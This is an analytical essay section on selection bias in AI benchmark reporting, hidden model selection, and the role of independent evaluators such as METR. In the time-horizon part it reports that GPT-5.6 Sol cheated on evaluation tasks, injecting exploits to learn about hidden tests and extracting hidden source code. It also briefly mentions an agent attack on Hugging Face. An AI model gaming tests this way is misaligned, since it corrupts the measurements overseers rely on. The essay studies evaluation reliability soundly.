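Medical researchers and psychologists faced a similar problem long before AI developers did, because journals preferred significant results and the rest stayed in file drawers. Robert Rosenthal (1979), in *The "File Drawer Problem" and Tolerance for Null Results*, asked how many unpublished studies it would take to overturn a published finding. A simple way to combine studies is to add up their z-scores, which measure each result in standard errors, and divide by the square root of the number of studies. If k published studies have z-scores that add up to T, the number of unpublished studies that would bring the combined result down to the 5% threshold is:

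file-drawer number = T² / 1.645² − k

Ten studies with z-scores of 2 have a total of 20, so the finding would remain statistically significant even with 137 unpublished studies. The formula assumes that the unpublished z-scores average zero, but if journals reject unfavourable results, the average may well be negative. With an average of −0.5, the finding would remain significant with at most 21 unpublished studies.

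John Copas and Dan Jackson (2004), in *A Bound for Publication Bias Based on the Fraction of Unpublished Studies*, instead calculated the largest bias that unpublished studies could cause. Write p for the share of studies that were published and s for the standard error of each study. If all the studies are equally precise, the bound is:

largest bias = s × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. In the worst case, journals published only the highest share p of the results, and the formula gives the average of those results. If half the studies are unpublished, the published average can be too high by at most 0.80 standard errors. If only one in 27 is published, the maximum is about 2.2 standard errors, slightly more than the 2.0 expected from the best of exactly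 27 attempts.

This bound requires normally distributed results, a known or assumed share p, and studies that measure a common underlying effect. When studies differ in precision, a weighted average of their standard errors replaces s. Copas and Jackson then also assume that more precise studies are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. These conditions suit repeated tests of one model better than tests of successive models that are supposed to improve. The bound is much narrower than a Manski bound because assuming normality makes extreme results rare.

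### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask a question about language models that is much like Rosenthal's. If a developer submits the best of k variants and it ranks ahead of another company's model on a leaderboard, how large can k be before the lead stops being evidence that the developer has a better model?

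The answer depends on how similar the variants are. In their model, scores are in units of their standard error, and the score of variant v is:

S(v) = μ(v) + √ρb · Z + √(ρw − ρb) · F + √(1 − ρw) · ε(v)

The true score of variant v is μ(v), and the other terms are independent standard normal errors. All models share Z, because some sets of questions are easier than others. Only the developer's own variants share F, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The error ε(v) is specific to one variant. The rival model's score consists of its own true score, the shared term in Z and its own error. The correlation is ρw between two variants' scores and ρb between a variant's score and the rival's.

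The lead, M, is the highest score among the variants minus the rival's score, so Z cancels out. Yang and Chen test the hypothesis that none of the variants is truly better than the rival. Nobody outside the company knows the true scores of the losing variants, so the test has to work for any values they could take under that hypothesis. The worst case is that every variant is exactly as good as the rival, because a weaker variant would be less likely to produce a large lead by luck and a stronger one would make the hypothesis false.

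In this worst case, the probability of a lead greater than m is:

P(M > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρw))ᵏ]

G combines the errors that all the variants' leads share, including the rival's own error. It has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 + ρw − 2ρb. For a fixed G, the remaining errors are independent. Φ(…) is then the probability that one variant's lead is at most m, and its kth power is the probability that all k leads are. Subtracting that power from 1 gives the probability that at least one lead exceeds m, and E averages this probability over G.

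An analyst divides the observed lead by its standard error and finds the largest number of attempts, k, for which the probability of a lead that large arising by chance is at most 5%. Repeating this for different values of ρw, the correlation between variants, gives a curve of tolerable hidden attempts. Each extra attempt makes a lucky lead more likely unless ρw = 1, in which case the variants rise and fall together and the number tolerated has no limit.

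If some variants are more similar than others, ρw has to be the lowest correlation between any two of them, because the average would be too optimistic. A family of 20 near-copies and one very different variant has a high average correlation, but the different variant still gives the developer a second real chance at a lucky score.

The same calculation can correct the lower bound in the eight-model example, with the threshold of 0.60 in place of the rival. A threshold has no sampling error, so the correlation between two variants' leads over it is ρw. Leads over a rival have the same correlation when ρb = 0.5, so the values Yang and Chen publish for that case also apply here. The table shows the one-sided 95% lower limit on the best true score among the variants behind the published 0.62.

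| Attempts behind the score | Standard errors to subtract | Lower limit with 500 questions | Lower limit with 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 0.584 | 0.609 |
| 27, correlation at least 0.86 | 2.31 | 0.570 | 0.604 |
| 27, correlation at least 0.56 | 2.68 | 0.562 | 0.602 |
| 27, independent | 2.895 | 0.557 | 0.600 |
| 100, independent | 3.283 | 0.549 | 0.597 |

Hidden attempts therefore reduce the lower bound by a few hundredths, and by less on a longer test. The correction grows slowly, because almost quadrupling the number of attempts adds less than half a standard error. With 5,000 questions, the conclusion that the developer had crossed the threshold by quarter 7 stops holding somewhere between 25 and 30 independent attempts. By contrast, a single withheld score removes the upper bound on the frontier score altogether.

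### Measuring the right correlation

Even an analyst who has all of a developer's variants would find it hard to say how similar they are. Yang and Chen trained five versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and tested them on MMLU's 14,042 general-knowledge questions and GSM8K's 1,319 mathematics questions. The typical correlation between two versions was about 0.90 across all the questions together, but 0.46 for the simple average of the two benchmark scores.

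The average gives both benchmarks equal weight, but the shorter one, GSM8K, has much more sampling error and accounted for 91% of the variance in the average score. The versions also agreed much less on GSM8K (a correlation of 0.40) than on MMLU (0.94). The lower figure is the right one for a leaderboard that ranks models by such an average, because using 0.90 would greatly understate the importance of hidden attempts.

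The figure also depends on what the analyst treats as random. The correlation of the average score is 0.46 if only the individual questions are treated as a sample, and 0.92 if MMLU's 57 subjects are also treated as a sample of possible subjects. The first figure is appropriate for predicting how the models would do on new questions in the same subjects, and the second for predicting how they would do on new subjects.

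Among 12 families of related public models, the lowest correlation between any two members of a family was 0.565. In six groups that the researchers trained themselves, the lowest correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. None of these models came from a leading company's private development, so the figures don't establish a minimum correlation for Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic.

### An audit of 394 leads

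Yang and Chen then examined the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by their average score on six benchmarks. They had each model's answers to 28,659 questions and looked at 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked model from another provider.

In 391 of the 394 claims, the lead was too small to pass a 5% significance test even if the provider had made only one attempt. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and the test requires 1.645. Hidden attempts hardly matter to these claims, because sampling error alone is enough to explain the leads. The 391 failures are not independent, since most models appear in two claims. They also don't mean that the scores are wrong, because two models can both be far above a threshold and still be too close to rank.

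Three leads passed the ordinary test. Assuming 27 hidden attempts and a correlation of at least 0.56, none of them passed the new one:

- The third-placed model's lead was 1.81 standard errors and lost its support at three attempts.
- The second-placed model's lead was 3.26 standard errors. It and its rival were so similar that the assumed correlation fell outside the range the formula covers. A Bonferroni correction, which works for any correlation but is usually stricter than necessary, supported the lead.
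- The first-placed model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, and its support depended on the correlation.

The table shows how many attempts the first-placed model's lead could survive. The last two columns allow for the possibility that the model was lucky in its estimated correlation with the rival, or in its estimated standard error, as well as in its score.

| Assumed minimum correlation | Attempts tolerated | Allowing for luck in the correlation with the rival | Allowing also for luck in the standard error |
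|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 82 | 30 |

With both allowances, the lead survives 27 attempts only if the correlation between the variants is at least 0.849. Depending on that correlation alone, the number of attempts it can survive under those allowances ranges from 7 to 30, and the leaderboard doesn't show which correlation is right. The method doesn't reject every lead, since on a later version of the leaderboard a lead of 3.01 standard errors survived 27 attempts under every adjustment in the main audit.

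The count of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and there is no evidence that any provider on the Open LLM Leaderboard made that many private attempts. Multiple public submissions are common, however. The leaderboard's history contains 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations. More than two-thirds of the organisations submitted at least two models, and 3.2% submitted at least 27.

### Tests on families with known members

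To check the formula, Yang and Chen pretended that only the winner in each of the 12 families of public models was visible. They adjusted the scores so that every family member was exactly as good as its rival, which meant that any large lead was luck. They then redrew the questions 100,000 times and picked the new winner each time. In all 12 families, large leads were no more common than the formula predicted, as a worst-case method requires.

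They repeated the exercise with the six groups of models they had trained, each against three rivals. The formula clearly failed in one of the 18 cases, where leads of more than 1.5 standard errors occurred in 18.9% of the simulations, compared with a predicted 18.5%. The variants' scores in that case had a different amount of sampling error from the rival's. The basic formula does not allow for such differences, but a version that does covered the case.

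These tests are good evidence that the mathematics works for families of three to 20 models, but they cannot show that the assumptions hold for a company's private variants. The largest gap is that the formula requires a fixed set of variants. The guarantee holds however a developer chooses among them, but not if it uses leaderboard results to train the next variant to do better. Companies have an obvious reason to do this. Yang and Chen had no private development records, so they could not verify that the set of variants was fixed for any of the claims they audited.

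Support for a lead also means only that at least one of the provider's variants is better than the rival, and that variant may not be the submitted one. The formula does limit how often an inferior submitted model will pass. A lead without support is not evidence that the provider tested anything in secret, or that its model is no better than the rival.

The method is strictest on Chatbot Arena, where each vote compares only two models. Variants from the same company therefore do not share a set of questions, and Yang and Chen found correlations near zero in public voting data, so each extra attempt is almost independent. They also cite an estimate by Solomon Messing that choosing among 27 variants can add 56 points to a score, or 32 if the evaluation averages over more sources of random error.

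A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the winner on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN, which Yang and Chen describe as a form of this sample splitting. In the paper's experiments with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reporting the winner's own score could be optimistic enough to change a decision about which system to use. Outsiders cannot apply the correction afterwards, because they have only the winner's score.

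### Looking for strategic reporting

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. A company might run twelve benchmarks once each, publish the eight on which its new model does well, and omit the other four. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) provide a way to look for this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the others work at Google DeepMind, which funded the study.

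They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible pairs. For model m and benchmark b, they assumed:

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b)))

C(m) is the model's capability and D(b) is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α(b) controls how steep it is. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the equation to all the scores at once puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on that scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A rise of 0.55 is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

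The equation predicts a score for every pair, so an analyst can check whether the scores developers choose to report are higher than expected from a model's other results. Ho and colleagues tested for strategic reporting and found no evidence of it. They also refitted the trend to random selections of the data and got a median slope of 0.54 units per year, almost the same as the original.

The second check shows that the trend does not depend on a handful of scores. But it removes scores at random, so it cannot show what would happen if developers systematically withheld low or high ones. If analysts knew nothing about the missing 81% of scores, the worst-case bounds on the average score over all pairs would be 0.81 wide. The much narrower interval around the slope depends on the assumption that one capability number per model is enough to predict the missing results.

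A null result is also weaker evidence when selection affects the capability estimate that scores are compared with. If a developer inflates all of a model's scores by a similar amount, the fitted capability rises to match them and no single score looks suspicious. The data include Epoch AI's own evaluations, which help because developers didn't choose them. Steady inflation would not change the trend's slope, but the trend would reach a given level too early. If every frontier model looked 0.1 units more capable than it was, the error would be about two months (0.1/0.55 of a year). Inflation that grew over time would also make the slope too steep.

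Specialisation can also look like selective reporting. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on programming. A company that preferred to report programming results could produce a similar pattern.

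The null result provides almost no reassurance about dangerous capabilities, because developers could report every commercial benchmark honestly and still withhold the results that matter most for safety. The data include tests such as MMLU, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and FrontierMath, on which developers usually want high scores, whereas they may want low scores on a weapons test. If no developer publishes a score on such a test, there is nothing to compare with the equation's prediction. The same applies to unannounced models, which are not in the data.

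### One final table, two histories

A leaderboard that shows only the leading models also leaves out results. In *Frontier Inference Under Repeated Partial Reporting*, Yanan Long calls each list of the best k models a top-k report. A terminal-only archive contains just the final list, while repeated reports also preserve earlier ones. Long argues that repeated lists can narrow down the paths the frontier could have taken, but that the final list alone may not be enough to tell when progress happened.

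Suppose today's list has a leader at 0.90 on a scale that ends at 1. If the leader a year ago was at 0.80, the remaining gap has halved in a year, and at that rate the frontier will reach 0.95 in another year. If the leader a year ago was at 0.88, the gap shrank by only a sixth, and reaching 0.95 will take almost four years. Someone with only today's list cannot choose between these forecasts. Last year's list would be enough to choose, provided the gap keeps shrinking by the same fraction each year.

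Long (2026), in *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations*, constructs a larger case with 1,000 systems in which two different histories lead to the same final table. Under the same model of the top scores, one history implies that the frontier takes 23.03 units of time to come within 0.05 of the ceiling, and the other implies 75.13. Adding more systems of the same kind to the final table would not reveal which history occurred. This is an identification problem like the one for missing scores, except that the missing information is earlier lists rather than particular results. The example is artificial, so it shows that an ambiguity this large is possible but not how common it is on real leaderboards.

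Long also tried to estimate the frontier's path from repeated lists, using Bayesian models that account for how a leaderboard selects its leaders. In 25 simulated histories, a model linking successive lists estimated the latest gap, and the time until it became negligible, better than simpler models did. However, it recovered the full path poorly, and its uncertainty intervals were badly calibrated, containing the true value less often than they should.

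Long's *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting* tested a simpler use, deciding whether the frontier would get close to its ceiling within a given time. The model using repeated lists decided correctly in 219 of 225 cases (97%). A comparable model using only the final list did equally well, so this result is not evidence that earlier lists improve the decision. In a separate comparison of 374 cases, however, the repeated lists led to much better estimates of the frontier's path.

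The tie does not contradict the example with 1,000 systems. Under both histories, the frontier will not come within 0.05 of the ceiling in 20 units of time, so an analyst forecasting whether it will doesn't need to know which history is true. In 50 units, it will under one history but not the other. A threshold forecast can therefore be reliable even when the date is very uncertain, but only if all the plausible dates fall on the same side of the deadline.

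On real archives, the results were worse. Long used the public histories of LiveBench and the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard as the main data, with votes from Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena) as a harder test. The proposed selection model failed four checks:

- It did not reliably recover the known answer from simulated data.
- It did not predict the records of the objective benchmarks well enough.
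- What it learned from benchmark scores did not transfer to users' votes.
- Its stated uncertainty was inaccurate.

Long had set the standards for these checks beforehand and rejected the model's stronger claims when it failed to meet them. The first failure is the most serious for anyone hoping to date a crossing this way, because the analyst knows the true history of simulated data and errors there cannot be attributed to an unusual leaderboard. A better selection model may still be possible, but no one should currently use this one to replace the worst-case bounds with a date.

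### What each method assumes

These methods deal with different parts of the selection problem, and each needs information that the published scores do not contain.

| Method | What the analyst assumes | What published data can test | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity curve | Normal errors, a fixed set of variants and a minimum correlation between them | The size of the published lead and its sampling error | Scores that the developer withheld completely |
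| Test for strategic reporting | A model of the scores that would appear without selection | Whether reported scores differ from that model's predictions | Tests with no published scores |
| Selection model | How capability changes and how scores affect publication | Whether the model predicts later or independent scores | Selection rules that fit the same data equally well |

Sensitivity curves yield the weakest claim. They do not estimate the number of hidden attempts, and readers can use their own values for the correlation. Tests for strategic reporting can reveal a problem, but a negative result may mean that the selection is too uniform or too complete to detect. Selection models need the most assumptions because only they estimate the missing scores.

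A small selection model for the eight-model example shows where its answer comes from. Suppose a model that reaches 0.60 is κ times as likely to have a published score as one that does not. Among the five published scores, one reaches 0.60 and four do not. If q is the share of all eight models that reach it, and these frequencies are exact, then:

q / (1 − q) = 1 / (4κ)

If publication does not depend on whether a score reaches the threshold, κ is 1 and q is 0.20. If the developer is half as likely to publish a score that reaches 0.60 as one that does not, perhaps because high scores cause alarm, q rises to 0.33. The published data are consistent with any κ from 0.25 to 1.75, which gives values of q from 0.50 down to 0.125. These limits equal the worst-case bounds on the share, four models in eight and one in eight. The selection model narrows the bounds only if the analyst has a reason other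 than the published scores to rule out part of the range for κ.

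## What independent evaluators add

An outside evaluator can sometimes supply a withheld score by running the test itself. In the eight-model example, if an evaluator measured 0.53 for the quarter 6 model, that would rule out a crossing in that quarter, just as a published 0.53 would, without anyone having to guess why the developer withheld its own score.

### When an outside score fills a gap

The laboratory's score can replace the missing one only if both come from the same model version and the same protocol. Developers test several versions before a release and often update the model afterwards. If the laboratory tested the version that customers use, its 0.53 is at best a lower bound for a research version without safeguards.

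Even one organisation's scores may not be comparable over time. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI warns that its datasets, graders and policies change, so readers should generally not compare scores from earlier system cards with the latest ones.

An evaluator can also widen a range that looked narrow. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some non-public material, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. A reader who had treated Anthropic's conclusion as an upper bound on the model's abilities now has less reason to do so, although METR's judgment does not mean that the risk was high.

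### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

METR estimates how long each task takes people, runs the model on the tasks, and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

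P(success on a task of length t) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is again an S-shaped curve, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. Fitting the curve means choosing h and β together, so results on short tasks also affect the estimated horizon.

A time-horizon estimate depends on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 for version 1.1, and its estimates for some models changed. It attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. A trend should therefore use estimates from one version of the suite, even when they all come from the same evaluator.

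### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship, in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

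The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

A cheating run counts as a failure if the question is how often Sol completes tasks within the rules, so no outcomes are missing. If the question is instead what Sol could have done without cheating, the result of an honest attempt is missing for every cheating run. The first and last rows then resemble worst-case bounds, because the first treats every missing outcome as a failure and the last treats every one as a success.

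Discarding the runs resembles assuming that results are missing at random, because it treats Sol as equally likely to succeed on the tasks where it cheated as on other tasks of the same length. That could be wrong in either direction, since a model might cheat because it can't solve a task or because cheating is quicker. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

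The outer figures may not be sharp bounds, because an added success does not always raise the fitted horizon. In a hypothetical example of this, a model attempts ten 1-hour tasks and ten 4-hour tasks, and cheats once at each length. It succeeds in eight of the nine honest runs on 1-hour tasks and six of the nine on 4-hour tasks. With only two task lengths, the fitted curve passes exactly through both success rates.

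| Cheating run on a 1-hour task | Cheating run on a 4-hour task | Success rates | Fitted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Failure | 8/10 and 6/10 | 7.1 hours |
| Discarded | Discarded | 8/9 and 6/9 | 8.0 hours |
| Success | Success | 9/10 and 7/10 | 9.5 hours |
| Success | Failure | 9/10 and 6/10 | 5.5 hours |
| Failure | Success | 8/10 and 7/10 | 35.4 hours |

The worst-case bounds are 5.5 and 35.4 hours, a much wider range than the 7.1 to 9.5 hours you get by counting both runs as failures and then both as successes. An extra success on a 1-hour task makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% sooner after the 4-hour mark. An extra success on a 4-hour task flattens the curve and moves the 50% point far beyond the tasks the model attempted.

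One run would matter much less in a suite of 228 tasks, but Sol cheated in many runs. Someone with METR's results for each run could search for the combinations of outcomes that give the lowest and highest horizons. The 11.3-hour figure also depends on METR having found all the cheating. Any cheating it missed counted as success and may have made the estimate too high.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That is a reasonable way to judge the risk from one model, but an analyst can't use the conclusion as new evidence about the trend, because METR partly inferred it from the trend.

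METR also concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Sol did not reach the lower "High" threshold either. A reader who trusts only METR has to allow that Sol may have reached High.

METR's conclusion was not fully independent of OpenAI either. METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that it understood the review to be about confidential information. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

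### A horizon with no upper limit

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart of time horizons. METR estimated the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate therefore has a lower bound but no upper bound. It shows that Mythos Preview passed a threshold of 8 hours, but not whether it passed one of 40 hours.

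To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the model usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 8 hours or longer, up from 14 in the previous version. Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeded at more than 80% of the tasks, so METR could not estimate its horizon precisely. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval that extended to 60 hours.

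Running the same tasks more often would reduce sampling error but wouldn't show where Mythos Preview starts to fail. Longer tasks would show this, but making them takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

The missing upper limit also makes it hard to rank the leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes Sol's 11.3-hour estimate as less impressive than Mythos's result. That estimate counts cheating as failure, and even its confidence interval extends well past 16 hours. If Sol's horizon was 71 hours, it could be longer or shorter than Mythos Preview's.

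### What four companies let METR publish

Outsiders at least knew about Mythos Preview and Sol. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models at the time. The companies also shared the models' raw reasoning and non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used them and how fast they were improving.

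The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they had considerable control over its contents. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and it could redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it left out some supporting details without notice. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft and made minor edits in response to their comments.

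Any company could also leave the exercise silently before approving the release of its information. The public therefore cannot tell whether companies other than the four named ones started it, just as it cannot tell whether developers have models they haven't announced.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced the process. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. As a result, some of the main findings describe the companies as a group. For example, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises evidence that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. This gives a lower bound on what the best agents could do. But estimating a trend requires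 scores for particular models on particular dates, and the group finding doesn't identify the model or the date.

### Who chooses the models and the dates

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models from between March 2023 and September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. As of 20 November 2026, the list had no report on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began releasing in September.

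METR can test a publicly released model without the developer's help, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, without its safeguards, or with access to its full reasoning. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. If a developer invites evaluators only when it expects an unremarkable result, every independent score may be accurate, but the evaluations that never took place might have produced much higher ones.

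An upper bound on a company's best model lasts only until the company trains a better one, which can happen quickly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed, under code names, three recent unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. The investigation took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022. Outsiders can now add these four models to their count and give the recent ones approximate dates.

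Including unreleased models also changed the estimated trend. METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic system card put the figure at about 1.7, and attributes the increase to the additional internal models. The earlier figure is within METR's confidence interval, but the difference suggests that a trend based only on released models would have understated the pace of progress.

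METR's access also showed how much a vague public statement can conceal. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which could mean 1.2 or 1.9. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below 2, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement therefore made 2 look like a firmer upper limit than it was in Anthropic's own analysis.

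METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, as long as METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

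That may be a good reason to redact, but it leaves readers dependent on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers who would interpret the evidence differently can't recalculate that range. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are still unsettled, so researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

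### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators more access and developers less control over publication. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have access to its systems, staff and documents much as employees do. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but could not query the model involved.

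Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer would have to give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing any request for information. The developer could redact narrowly defined sensitive information but not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions.

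In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar commitment. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month also pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access.

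Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
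|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR has the third level, so it can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, has the first level, so Anthropic could still stop it from publishing an unwelcome result. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

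Embedded evaluators may not fill the gaps in a capability trend. Charnock and colleagues recommend a minimum programme that covers the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and whether models behave as intended. None of these requires publishing a capability score.

Evaluators could narrow the bounds considerably by reporting only whether any model has reached a given threshold. Suppose that, in the eight-model example, an embedded evaluator reports at the end of quarter 5 that none of the developer's models, released or unreleased, has reached 0.60 under the stated protocol. Based on the public record alone, a model could have first reached 0.60 at any time up to quarter 7. The evaluator's report rules out any time before the end of quarter 5. If the evaluator issued a similar report every quarter until a model reached 0.60, outsiders could date the crossing to within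 three months without learning any model's score or how many models the developer had.

The evaluator could make that statement only if someone had tested every model and the evaluator was sure that the developer had not hidden one. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and consider the two highest not yet feasible. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

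## Whether the bounds can support a threshold forecast

A wide range of possible crossing dates can still be useful. Three tests help to judge it: whether it excludes any dates that people would otherwise take seriously, whether its earliest and latest dates lead to the same action, and whether one more disclosure would narrow it. These tests apply whether a developer has already crossed the threshold or models have yet to reach it.

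### When OpenAI reached its Critical cyber threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working exploits of every severity, without human intervention. The other is that, given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI made these statements about the threshold in the summer of 2026:

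| Date | Model | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, but below Critical |
| 6 August | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol | High, as before |
| 7 August | Astra, then unreleased | "Cannot rule out" Critical |
| 18 August | Astra | "May meet" the Critical threshold |
| 1 September | Astra | Meets the Critical threshold |

The first statement is from Sol's system card and the second is from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to that card. The statements about Astra are from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra* (all 2026).

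The dates 6 August and 1 September concern different models, so they do not show that OpenAI crossed the threshold in the 26 days between them. OpenAI said in its 7 August post that it had tested Astra over the previous few days and concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It therefore reached that conclusion privately on 6 August, the same day it published a High rating for Sol. Sol's rating does not establish the earliest date on which OpenAI could have had any Critical model.

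The system card of 9 July is a better starting point only if no unreleased OpenAI model, including an early version of Astra, had reached Critical by then. In that case, the crossing came between 9 July and 1 September, a window of 54 days. Otherwise, the public record gives no earliest date for the crossing.

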